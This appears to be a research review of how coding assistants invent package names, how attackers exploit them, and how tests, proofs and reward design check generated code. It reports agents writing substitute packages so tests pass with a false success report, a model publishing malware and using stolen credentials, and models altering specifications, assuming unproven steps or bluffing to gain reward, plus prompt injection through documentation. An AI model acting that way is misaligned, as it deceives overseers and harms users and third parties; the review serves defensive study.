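One model, MiniMax-M3, did much better. It reasons at length before it answers, and it hallucinated on 31% of the requests for nonexistent packages and features and on 50% of those for npm and Rust packages. So training can reduce the problem. But the model used up its output limit without giving an answer on 28 of 361 requests, eight of them solvable. Reasoning also doesn't reliably help. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, hallucinated on 68% of all the impossible requests, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which doesn't reason first, did so on 37%.

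These rates are much higher than Churilov's because the requests contained false names. DeepSeek V3.2 invented 4.80% of the package names in its ordinary answers, yet it accepted all 22 nonexistent npm and Rust packages that Dasu and colleagues planted. Few users ask for packages that don't exist, but some will copy a name from another model's answer or from an out-of-date guide. The study is also limited as evidence about size because it included no closed models, and the 12 smallest models ran in a compressed form that may have made them worse.

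### Models that can look things up

All of these studies tested models without tools, and developers have since replaced most of the models. Current agents can search the web and query a registry, so they might invent package names much less often, but no published study seems to have measured this.

The closest tests are older or less direct. Park's *Slopsquatting*, written for the security company Trend Micro, evaluated coding agents with reasoning and web search in 2025. It reports that tools such as Claude Code, Codex and a version of Cursor with live validation reduced the risk of invented packages but didn't eliminate it. *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting* tested Rubino's own lookup tool on 30 names that models were known to invent. The ten models accepted between 0% and 87% of the names without the tool, and between 0% and 3% with it.

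More recent evidence concerns version numbers, which models can also get wrong when they rely on memory. *YUL* (2026) found that Claude Code with Opus 5.5 chose outdated versions in 29% of its runs, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. The agents made few such errors when an install command looked up the version. When they had to write a version label from memory, as in the files that control automated builds on GitHub, they chose an outdated one every time. These versions exist, so the results don't measure how often models invent packages. They suggest that a strong model with access to tools still makes mistakes wherever its work doesn't require a lookup.

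An agent that fails to find a package won't necessarily report the problem. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents had to set up projects that needed a package they couldn't download. Some wrote a substitute for the missing package so that the tests would pass, and one of the systems running the agents then reported a successful installation.

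## Does a registry or documentation entry settle the question?

Most of the checks described so far treat a registry or an official document as the authority. Lookup tools compare finished code with the registry's list of names, PackMonitor restricts models to that list, and Adaptive Unlearning uses it to label training data. But a registry entry only shows that somebody has taken a name, not that the package is the right one or that it is safe to install.

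Code can be right when the lookup finds nothing, and wrong when it finds an entry:

| What the assistant writes | Registry entry under that name | Is the code right? |
|---|---|---|
| `import tabula`, to read tables from PDF files | Yes, for an unrelated package | Yes, with tabula-py installed |
| `pip install tabula`, for the same purpose | Yes, for an unrelated package | No |
| `import Service from '@ember/service'`, in an Ember project | None | Yes |
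| `npm install @ember/service` | None | No |

Ember is a JavaScript framework for building websites. Its main package contains modules, such as `@ember/service`, that code can import but that have no registry entries of their own. Importing `@ember/service` is correct and trying to install it is wrong, but a registry lookup finds no entry in either case. A checker therefore has to record whether a name came from an import or an install command.

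### Correct code that a lookup rejects

Comparing names with a stored list can produce many false alarms. Churilov used lists from 2025 in the first three versions of the study of five models. The fourth version discards text that could not be a package name and checks the rest against the live registries. The number of distinct invented names fell sharply:

| | PyPI | npm |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as invented in earlier versions | 2,299 | 1,146 |
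| Fragments of code, such as file paths and placeholders | −313 | −383 |
| Names that the registry's rules forbid | −81 | −150 |
| Import names of real packages | −54 | not applied |
| Packages that existed before the model named them | −84 | −77 |
| Unclear | −21 | 0 |
| Counted as invented in the fourth version | 1,746 | 536 |

The correction removed 24% of the PyPI names and 53% of the npm names. About 60% of the removed names were fragments of code, so the fault was in the program that extracted names from the answers, not in the registry. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, had the same problem with a tool that checks a model's packages and requests new code when it finds a bad one. An early version mistook ordinary English words for package names. After they rewrote the extraction step and added a table of import names, the tool ran out of attempts on about 30% of requests, down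 from 79%.

Only 54 of the names that Churilov removed are import names, but models use them often. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they made up 189 of the 296 mentions that no longer count as inventions. Twenty-six of the 54 had been on the list of names that all five models supposedly invented, although the code containing them was correct.

This correction covers only Python, so four Ember modules remain on the shared list and make up 148 of its 209 npm mentions. Models sometimes try to install these modules, which is an error, but some of the 148 mentions may be correct imports.

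The correction may also accept too many packages. The old lists lacked 161 packages that existed by the time a model named them, and Churilov now treats all of these as real. Somebody could have registered some of them to exploit names that earlier models had invented. Krishna and colleagues' rule about release dates would catch some of those.

### Wrong packages that a lookup accepts

Raj and Sahu tried to catch registered look-alikes with a two-layer detector. It looks up each name on PyPI, and if the name exists, a classifier examines the name and the package's registry metadata, such as its maintainers and links. They ran the detector on code that two Llama models had written for 300 requests, about a third of which were meant to make the models invent packages. It flagged 179 of 823 package names. Of these, 89 were absent from PyPI, and the other 90 were registered names that a simple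 lookup would have accepted.

The estimate that about half of the invented packages were already on PyPI, as squats or low-quality look-alikes, is probably too high. At least 54 of the 90 flags were for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are all import names of real packages. `pil` alone accounts for 36, and correct code loads Pillow with `import PIL`.

The detector has a table that links import names to package names, but uses it only when PyPI has no entry under the import name. Raj and Sahu chose this order for security. If the detector checked the table first, an attacker could register a package under an import name, and the detector would inspect the real package instead of the attacker's. The precaution makes sense for install commands, which fetch whatever has that exact name, but it causes false alarms for imports. Churilov handles this better by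 excusing an import name only if the model never tries to install it.

So the 50% figure doesn't establish how often models recommend a look-alike. It does show that PyPI has entries under the import names of at least six well-known packages. A model that guesses the install name of one of these packages from its import name will fetch the look-alike. In the PDF example, tabula-py's FAQ warns that an installed copy of `tabula` conflicts with tabula-py and can stop `from tabula import read_pdf` from working. The user has to remove `tabula` before installing tabula-py.

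Two of the classifier's ten features, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, supply 82% of its signal. A hand-written rule based on those two features did just as well. PyPI's public data rarely includes the number of maintainers, and an attacker can easily add a link. Raj and Sahu did not test packages with metadata faked to look genuine.

Tests of such detectors can also hide the problem. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) compared a registry-only detector with one that adds metadata, on 1,734 cases. The metadata could add warnings but not remove those raised by the registry lookup, so it could not correct false alarms. The test labels followed the same registry rules as the detector, so a registered look-alike would presumably have counted as a real package.

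### Slopsquatting in practice

Attackers can deliberately create false passes by publishing packages under names that models invent. The security researcher Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted which invented package names came up repeatedly, including `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, has a real command-line tool, but users install it as an optional part of another package. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name in January 2024. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it was downloaded 30,000 times over the next three months. According to Aikido's *Slopsquatting AI package hallucination attacks*, Alibaba was lucky that Lanyado found the name before an attacker did.

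The name `react-codeshift` spread without anyone planning it. In October 2025 a developer added 47 machine-written "skills" (instruction files for agents) to a public code repository. At least two included a command to run `react-codeshift`, a name that apparently blends those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Other developers copied the files, one of which was translated into Japanese, and by January 2026 the command was in 237 repositories. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, then registered the name with an empty package.

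Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that a package named in agent skill files was downloaded about 74 times on its first day. That is normal, because security scanners and copies of the registry automatically fetch new packages. Downloads of an unused package then stop, but this one continued to get between one and four a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skill files, which is plausible, although download counts don't show whether an agent or a person downloaded the package. A model that never invents names would still be at risk, because the name came from its instructions.

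Neither package harmed anyone, but the same weakness affects other things that agents fetch by name. A GitHub repository's address combines the owner's name with the repository's name. Users often give only the repository's name, so the model has to supply the owner. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models for commands to download 15 popular repositories, 100 times each. The models named the wrong owner in 0.9% of cases for repositories created between 2013 and 2018, and in 92.4% for those created in 2025. In 27% of the answers about the newer repositories, the owner did not exist, so an attacker could have registered that account.

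Looking up the owner mostly solved the problem. In further tests with the agent Cursor CLI, 93.4% of the addresses were correct when the agent searched the web, compared with 0.9% when it did not. But the agent skipped the search in about a third of the runs that produced an address. Searching also often failed for a repository with an ambiguous name, where even the safest wording produced a wrong owner about half the time.

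Spira and colleagues then planted a repository with hidden instructions under an invented address. Six coding assistants downloaded it and followed the instructions in 20% to 65% of trials. A package usually has to run before it can do harm, but here the text alone misdirected the assistants.

Names of agent skills show the same pattern. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that 15% of the distinct skill names that models invented matched the names of packages on PyPI or npm. A tool that checked those names against a package registry would find an entry and report no problem. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a related risk, in which an agent looking for a tool called `report_finance` loads a malicious one called `report`.

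### Documentation that leads to the wrong package

Official documentation can contain the same mistakes. Many websites now publish an `llms.txt` file, which describes the site for AI agents. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) counted 584,107 of these files and found that a plugin had produced two thirds of them. A few contained prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to take control of a model that reads it.

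Mugglehead's *Faulty website documentation could trick artificial intelligence agents into installing malware* reports that in August 2026 the security researcher Alon Hertz examined 8,265 such files on 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors. On 120 of the domains, a file pointed to at least one package or web domain that nobody had registered. Possible causes include typing errors, abandoned packages and model-written text.

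Hertz registered some of these names with test packages that sent a signal when someone installed them. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, a signal came from a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Before Hertz registered the names, a tool that compared the documentation with the registry would have detected the missing packages. Once somebody registers a name, it appears in both places, and an agent that checks both will still install the wrong package.

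An AI model has carried out this kind of attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security test in which a fictional company's setup instructions named a Python package that did not exist. Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI under that name. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected by mistake. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package before PyPI's security systems removed it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs packages to check them for malware. The model used the scanner's credentials to get further into that company's systems.

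Attackers can also tamper with the servers that supply documentation to agents. One such server, Context7, has more than 8 million npm downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. It let library maintainers add instructions for AI assistants. SC Media's *Context7 MCP Server flaw could allow malicious instructions for AI assistants* explains that the security company Noma Labs found the server passed these on without checking them, so an attacker could list a fake library and wait for an agent to request its documentation. The US government's vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, covers versions up to 2.1.2 and lists the possible results as stolen credentials and deleted files.

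Andrew Ng introduced Context Hub, which distributes documentation that its users contribute. LAP blog's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* describes a test in which a poisoned document led agents to add invented packages to a project. daily.dev's *Documentation can contain malicious instructions for agents* reports that this worked on Anthropic's Haiku model every time and on Sonnet 53% of the time, while the larger Opus reliably avoided it. Even with a stronger model, an agent that looks everything up gives attackers more chances to reach it than one that works from memory. The studies in which documentation improved code all supplied genuine pages.

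### How often people register invented names

Churilov estimates how often names invented by the models become packages. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (1.1%) had a registry entry about six months later. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of these packages. Of the other three, one had contained malware that npm removed, one was an empty name reservation, and one was a package without code. Researchers and defenders also register names to keep attackers from using them, so the number of attacks could be from one to 23.

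The list of package names that all five models had invented was meant for the registries' security teams but was accidentally public from April 30 to November 7, 2026. This made it possible to test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. People registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group.

Churilov's main comparison, specified in advance, used names of similar length and frequency. None of 87 published names gained an entry, compared with 2 of 101 names that four of the five models had invented. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of publication runs from a decrease of 6.9 percentage points to an increase of 2.5. This offers limited reassurance about publishing such lists, because the archived copy had only 20 downloads and the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to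 10.5%.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the experiment began. Thirteen of these were on npm, which had replaced the malware with placeholder packages, so a lookup for those names still finds an entry. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone. A tool can detect this history by also checking OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages.

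### When the registry labels training data

A false pass during training could affect everyone who uses the model. Adaptive Unlearning reinforces any name on PyPI's list, including an invented one that an attacker registered before the developers copied the list. Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which Churilov calls oracle poisoning. A training reward for naming packages that exist would have the same flaw.

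At the rate of registration in 2026, accidental poisoning would affect only about one invented name in 100. A deliberate attack could do more by targeting the names that all five models invent, since models mention those far more often than most invented names. The registries' rules make such an attack harder. When Churilov sent them the earlier, longer list, PyPI's security team replied that outsiders could register only 41 of the PyPI names on it. The security company Socket judged that 12 of the 18 npm names were open to registration.

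Using an older copy of the registry reduces the risk of reinforcing an attacker's package, but it also leads training to suppress genuine new packages. In Churilov's data, 84 PyPI packages already existed but were missing from the old list, and 22 invented PyPI names gained entries after the models had produced them. These counts cover different periods, so they don't show which error is more common. Developers could avoid both errors by giving recently registered names the neutral mark that Adaptive Unlearning uses for ordinary text, so that training neither reinforces nor suppresses them.

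### Age, downloads and other evidence

A package's age is easy to check because registries publish release dates. Some installers, including pnpm for JavaScript and uv for Python, can refuse releases newer than a chosen date or age. This gives the registry time to find and remove malware before anyone installs it. However, an attacker can register a name early and keep the package harmless until the waiting period ends. Comparing the release date with the end of the model's training data has a similar weakness, because a package flagged as too new for one model will pass the same check for later models with more recent training data.

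Waiting helps only if somebody detects the malware in the meantime. *MalGuard* (2025) tested an automatic scanner on 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks. The scanner flagged 144, and human reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious. PyPI removed 109 of them. Most of the 31 false alarms were harmless test packages. The number of false alarms is very low for the number of packages scanned, but the reviewers looked only at flagged packages, so the test doesn't show how much malware the scanner missed.

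Download counts are poor evidence of safety because a successful attack raises them. `huggingface-cli` had 30,000 downloads in three months, enough to pass many popularity thresholds that genuine packages for specialised tasks would fail. Raj and Sahu report the same problem with their own signals, which can make a new but legitimate package look suspicious for months.

Provenance records, which are signed statements linking a package file to its source repository and build process, are harder to fake. If a user already knows which project they want, the record can confirm that the file came from there. It doesn't show that the project is trustworthy, since an attacker can build malware in their own repository and get a valid record for it. The user also can't rely on the model's memory for the correct repository, because the models in Spira and colleagues' tests often named the wrong owner.

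A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by letting agents install only packages on an approved list. Someone then decides whether a package is suitable and safe before an agent needs it, and a poisoned document can't get an agent to install a package that isn't on the list. But someone also has to review each package and its later versions, although age, provenance and scan results can help reviewers decide which to check first. An approved list also doesn't stop an agent from following other malicious instructions, such as those the Context7 flaw allowed. Because some agents write their own substitute for a package they can't install, the tool that enforces the list should make the agent stop and ask for approval.

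## Does code that passes its checks do what was asked?

An approved list can determine which packages an agent may use, but not whether the agent uses them correctly. Tests are the main way to catch code that runs but gives the wrong output, though they are much better at showing that a program is wrong than that it is right. One failing input proves that the program has a fault, but however many tests pass, the inputs they don't cover remain unchecked.

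Suppose a user who extracts tables from PDF files wants to know how many different pages a selection such as `"1-3,5"` covers. An assistant might write this (made-up) function:

```
def count_pages(selection):
    total = 0
    for part in selection.split(","):
        if "-" in part:
            first, last = part.split("-")
            total += int(last) - int(first) + 1
        else:
            total += 1
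    return total
```

| Input | Right answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|
| `"4"` | 1 | 1 |
| `"1-3"` | 3 | 3 |
| `"1-3,5"` | 4 | 4 |
| `"1-3,2-5"` | 5 | 7 |

The function passes the first three tests but fails the fourth because it counts pages 2 and 3 twice when ranges overlap. The first three tests already run every line of the code, so a line-coverage tool would report 100%.

Trying every input is possible only for very simple functions. A function of two 64-bit whole numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, which would take about 10^22 years to test at a billion a second. Passing tests still counts as evidence. If the inputs were a random sample of real use, 300 passes in a row would show with 95% confidence that the function fails less than about 1% of the time. But people and models usually choose test inputs deliberately, and an author who forgot about overlapping ranges when writing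 the function may well forget them again when writing the tests.

Analysing the code instead of running it doesn't remove the limit. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, such as counting pages correctly, no tool can decide for every program whether it has that property. If a tool could do this for counting pages, it could also be used to find out whether any given program ever stops. One could write a new program that first runs the given program and then counts pages by a method known to be right. The new program counts correctly if the given program stops, and otherwise never gives an answer. But Alan Turing had already proved in 1936 that no tool can determine for every program whether it stops.

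The theorem still allows a tool that is right whenever it gives a verdict but sometimes gives none. It also allows proofs about particular programs.

### Wrong patches that pass

Researchers noticed early that weak tests made models look better than they were. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which adds automatically generated inputs to HumanEval's short problems. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), the enlarged benchmark had 81 times as many tests, and pass rates fell by 13.6% to 15.3% on average.

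More recent studies use whole projects. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, a model writes a patch (a set of code changes). The benchmark runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some must go from failing to passing, and the rest must keep passing. The projects' developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may not separate every right fix from every wrong one.

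Four studies rechecked patches that had passed these tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of each project's tests, then generated new ones to look for differences between the patches and the developers' own fixes. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) include that study's counts in an audit of 33 studies. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used deliberately faulty patches to find and fill gaps in the tests. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) had language models search for inputs on which a patch and the developers' fix behave differently. The AI evaluation organisation METR asked maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, whether they would merge the patches (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

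| Study | Patches that had passed | Second check | Did not pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | 877 from three systems | All of the project's tests | 68 (8%) |
| | The same 877 | Generated tests for differences from the developers' fix | 260 (30%) |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | Strengthened tests | 2,184 (20%) |
| Ma and colleagues | 425 from Claude Opus 4.8 | Search for differences from the developers' fix | 134 (32%) |
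| METR | 265 from five models | Review by maintainers | About half, after an adjustment |

The lowest figure is the most reliable, because a patch can behave differently from the developers' fix without being wrong. Researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches that behaved differently and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Ma and colleagues' figure has the same weakness, because their search treats any such difference as evidence of an error.

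In one case from Yu and colleagues, an issue asked for a change in how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The password has to be text, so the developers' fix converts it, but 25 patches left out the conversion. All 25 passed the original test, which used only the password "secret", but they fail a new test with a password that isn't text. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords, so whether these patches are wrong depends on how much a programmer should infer. Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests lowered the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

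METR had four maintainers from three projects review the patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% becomes 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and others because they worked but didn't meet the project's standards of style and quality.

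The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

An agent's own tests are also weak evidence. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B at the point where one of the agent's tests first passed. When the agent had run the file or module that the hidden tests belong to, 28% of its patches still failed those tests. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a Django issue for which a generated test failed on the original code and passed on the agent's patch, as a good test should. The patch was still wrong, but the test missed the error because it covered only part of the required behaviour.

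Revising patches until they pass generated tests increases the number of both correct and incorrect patches that pass. Wu and colleagues report an experiment in which two older models revised their code against generated tests. After revision, 22 more patches from each model passed these tests, but the number that also passed the hidden tests rose by only 8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9 for GPT-4o.

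### Tests that reject right code

*Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that a benchmark counts every accepted patch as correct until someone shows it is wrong. More tests would expose more wrong patches, but they can also reject correct ones. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the developers' fix, and had to revise or remove them.

The original tests have this fault too. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. Because the audit covered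 only tasks that o3 didn't solve reliably, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of it.

OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce some of the fixes or task descriptions from memory. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged that the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks was tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes, while a panel of engineers put the share at 9.4%.

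Even when a patch is known to be wrong, it can be hard to find tests that reject it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) confirmed 484 wrong patches that had passed the tests of SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks for agents. New tests caught only 264 of them. The study kept a new test only if it also accepted the patches not known to be wrong. For many tasks, the only such patch was the developers' own.

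### Proving that a program is right

If tests can't establish that a program is right, a user could demand a mathematical proof, which covers every permitted input at once. A proof needs a formal specification, which states in a logical language what the program must guarantee. The following made-up example is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier. It finds the highest number in a list of pages:

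```
method HighestPage(pages: array<int>) returns (top: int)
  // specification
  requires pages.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < pages.Length ==> pages[k] <= top
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < pages.Length && pages[k] == top
{
  top := pages[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < pages.Length
    // loop invariants
    invariant 1 <= i <= pages.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> pages[k] <= top
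    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && pages[k] == top
  {
    if pages[i] > top { top := pages[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line limits the guarantee to lists with at least one page. The two `ensures` lines specify that no page on the list is higher than the result and that the result is on the list.

A list can have any length, so the verifier can't check the loop by following every possible run. It relies on loop invariants, which are statements that hold before every pass through the loop. Here they amount to "`top` is the highest of the first `i` pages". The verifier uses an automatic logic solver to check three steps:

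1. Before the first pass, `i` is 1 and `top` is the first page, so the statement is true.
2. If the statement is true before a pass, comparing `top` with the next page makes it true for one page more.
3. When the loop ends, `i` equals the length of the list, so the statement covers every page and the specification holds.

The verifier also checks that the loop ends and that the program never reads beyond the end of the list. If all the checks succeed, the program meets its specification for every list of one or more pages. If a check fails, the program may be wrong, but a correct program may also fail because its invariant is too weak or the solver ran out of time.

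Verification shows only that a program meets its specification. Without the first `ensures` line, a program consisting of `top := pages[0]`, which always returns the first page on the list, would also pass verification with a valid proof.

### Training models to write proofs

Writing invariants takes expertise, which has limited the use of proofs, but models can learn to do it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained Qwen models by reinforcement learning with a verifier. The model receives a specification, writes the code and the proof, and can consult the verifier over as many as 20 turns. So that the model can still learn from a task on which every attempt fails, the reward gives partial credit for proof obligations, the separate statements that the verifier has to establish:

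```
reward =  weighted share of the proof obligations met
         + 2  if the whole program verifies without cheating
         - 1  if the model changed the specification
         - 3  if the model assumed something it had to prove
```

The largest model, with 35 billion parameters, improved from 66.1% to 93.5% on unseen programs from DafnyBench, a collection of mostly small Dafny programs. With an all-or-nothing reward, it reached only 71.0%. On formal versions of issues from SWE-bench Verified, the model improved from 56.3% to 100%. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers reported the version of the model that scored best on the same test tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 97% on both sets without this training, so writing code with a proof for a given specification is no longer the main obstacle on tasks like these.

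Before training with the penalties, the models changed the specification in 10% to 45% of their DafnyBench submissions, depending on their size. By the end of training, the largest model had almost stopped doing this. In another case, no program could satisfy the specification, so the model told the verifier to assume the missing step, and the verifier accepted the whole program. A separate check caught the assumption. In the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past that check.

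Such checks can stop a model from weakening a specification, but they don't help if the specification was weak from the start. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with Dafny specifications. Its average reward on unseen problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly through degenerate solutions. In a problem about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result be zero or more, so the model wrote code that returned 0. In a problem about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model's code called it.

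The farm program is correct, but whoever wrote the specification had already solved the problem. Tan found these cases by inspecting the recorded answers to five problems, so they don't show how much of the 58.1% came from shortcuts.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 with reasonably faithful and demanding specifications. On these, the 7-billion-parameter model ended training with an average reward of 9.7%. A 30-billion-parameter model that could make up to four attempts and read the verifier's messages solved 31.1%. The two systems differ in too many ways to tell what caused the improvement.

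### From the request to the specification

In all of these experiments, the model received a formal specification. A user's request is usually in plain words, so somebody has to translate it. The *SWE-Proof* experiments by Ma and colleagues measured how much depends on that step, using Claude Opus 4.8 and three verification systems:

| What the model worked from | Passed the hidden tests | Passed the tests and a further check |
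|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% | 58.2% (search for differences) |
| The issue and its own formal specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% (proof) |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% (proof) |
| A correct specification in structured plain language | 97.8% | 80.0% (search for differences) |

A correct formal specification helped considerably, but one the model wrote itself did not. The high proof rate in the second row is weak evidence that the code was right, because the model proved it against its own reading of the issue. In a separate test of the specifications alone, only 56% passed an audit by other models. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was covering only part of the behaviour the issue required.

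The third row shows how much a correct specification helps, but users can't expect to have specifications like these. The process that produced them had access to the developers' fix and the hidden tests, neither of which exists for a new task. The specifications also reveal which functions need changing, and that information alone raised the model's score on the tests to 88.2%.

A proof about a real project also has to match the code that runs. Verifiers often can't read a project's code directly, so in these experiments the model proves a program correct in another notation and then writes a matching patch. In the reinforcement-learning study, Ma and colleagues tested both parts on 109 issues. At the end of training, 87.2% of the formal programs passed verification, but only 72.5% of the patches passed the hidden tests. So for at least 14.7% of the issues, the model proved a program correct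 but submitted a patch that failed.

No proof can establish that a specification matches what the user wanted. If the user in the first example had asked only how many pages `"1-3,2-5"` covers, both 5 and 7 would be defensible answers. A programmer could write a specification for either and prove that a program meets it. Only the user can decide between them, and an assistant that noticed the ambiguity could ask.

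Some requests have no useful formal specification. When Ma and colleagues applied the *SWE-Proof* method to 266 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, it failed on 22 because the developers' change had no effect that such a specification could describe. Most of these changes only renamed or moved code, presumably to make it clearer. A human reviewer or a model trained to judge code has to assess whether they succeeded.

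Speed can be partly proved, since a specification can limit the number of steps a program takes, but its running time on the user's computer, with the user's files, still has to be measured. It is harder still to prove that a program suits its purpose. A programmer could prove that a program correctly handles every list of tables from tabula-py, but the program would still be useless to someone whose PDF files are scanned images, because the list would be empty.

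## Does rewarding checked answers teach honesty?

A checker can confirm only some answers, so training a model against one may not teach it to claim only what it can support, as developers hope. If a model labels the earlier `count_pages` function buggy and gives the call `count_pages("1-3,2-5")` as evidence, a program can run the call and confirm the bug. If the model labels the function correct, a program can only run tests, and a reward based on the three tests that the function passes would reinforce a false answer.

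In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov worked out when this kind of reward teaches a model to bluff. They gave two small code models short Python functions, half of them correct and half with one change that broke them. The model had to answer "correct", or "buggy" with a counterexample, which is a call on which the function goes wrong. A program ran that call on the function and on the correct version, and accepted the counterexample if the function crashed, ran out of time or gave a different result. The rewards were:

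```
"correct"                            b, with no check
"buggy", counterexample accepted     r
"buggy", counterexample rejected     0
```

Hidden tests could have exposed every false "correct", but the researchers deliberately left them out of the reward. Each buggy program therefore represents a program with a bug that testing misses, and falsely calling it correct is always rewarded.

### When bluffing pays more

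Let *p* be the probability that a counterexample is valid. On a buggy program, a bluff earns *b* for certain, while an attempt at a counterexample earns *pr* on average. In a GRPO group of *n* answers, *k* of them bluffs, the expected advantages over the group's average are

```
bluff      (n - k)/n × (b - p × r)
attempt    k/n × (p × r - b)
```

Whatever the mix, the attempts have the advantage when *pr* is greater than *b*. Honesty, measured as the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy, should therefore survive training if *pr*/*b* is greater than 1. (This version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would move the threshold.)

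One of the two models, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, started with *p* = 0.735. The table works through a group split evenly between bluffs and attempts, with *b* = 0.3:

| Reward for a valid counterexample | *pr*/*b* | Bluff earns | Attempt earns on average | Group average | Training reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to *b* (0.3) | 0.735 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.26 | Bluffing |
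| Twice *b* (0.6) | 1.47 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.37 | Finding counterexamples |

Equal rewards favour bluffing for any model that sometimes fails to find a bug. For this model, that advantage disappears when *r* reaches 1.36 times *b*. The same comparison applies to abstention, with the roles reversed, because "I don't know" is the answer with the certain reward.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained both code models at several ratios. These are the results at the end of training:

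| *pr*/*b* | Qwen2.5-Coder: buggy programs called buggy | Qwen2.5-Coder: correct programs called correct | Phi-3.5-mini: buggy programs called buggy | Phi-3.5-mini: correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

Just below the threshold, both models ended up calling almost everything correct. Across seven settings, including abstention on maths problems, every run above the threshold ended with honesty above 20%. However, the code runs show only that the threshold is between 0.95 and 2, and the researchers did each run only once.

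The reward mostly changed how readily the models labeled programs "buggy". Even a good ratio did little to improve the models' ability to tell correct programs from buggy ones. At a ratio of 2, accuracy averaged over the two kinds of program was about 3 percentage points higher than before training.

### What the simple rule misses

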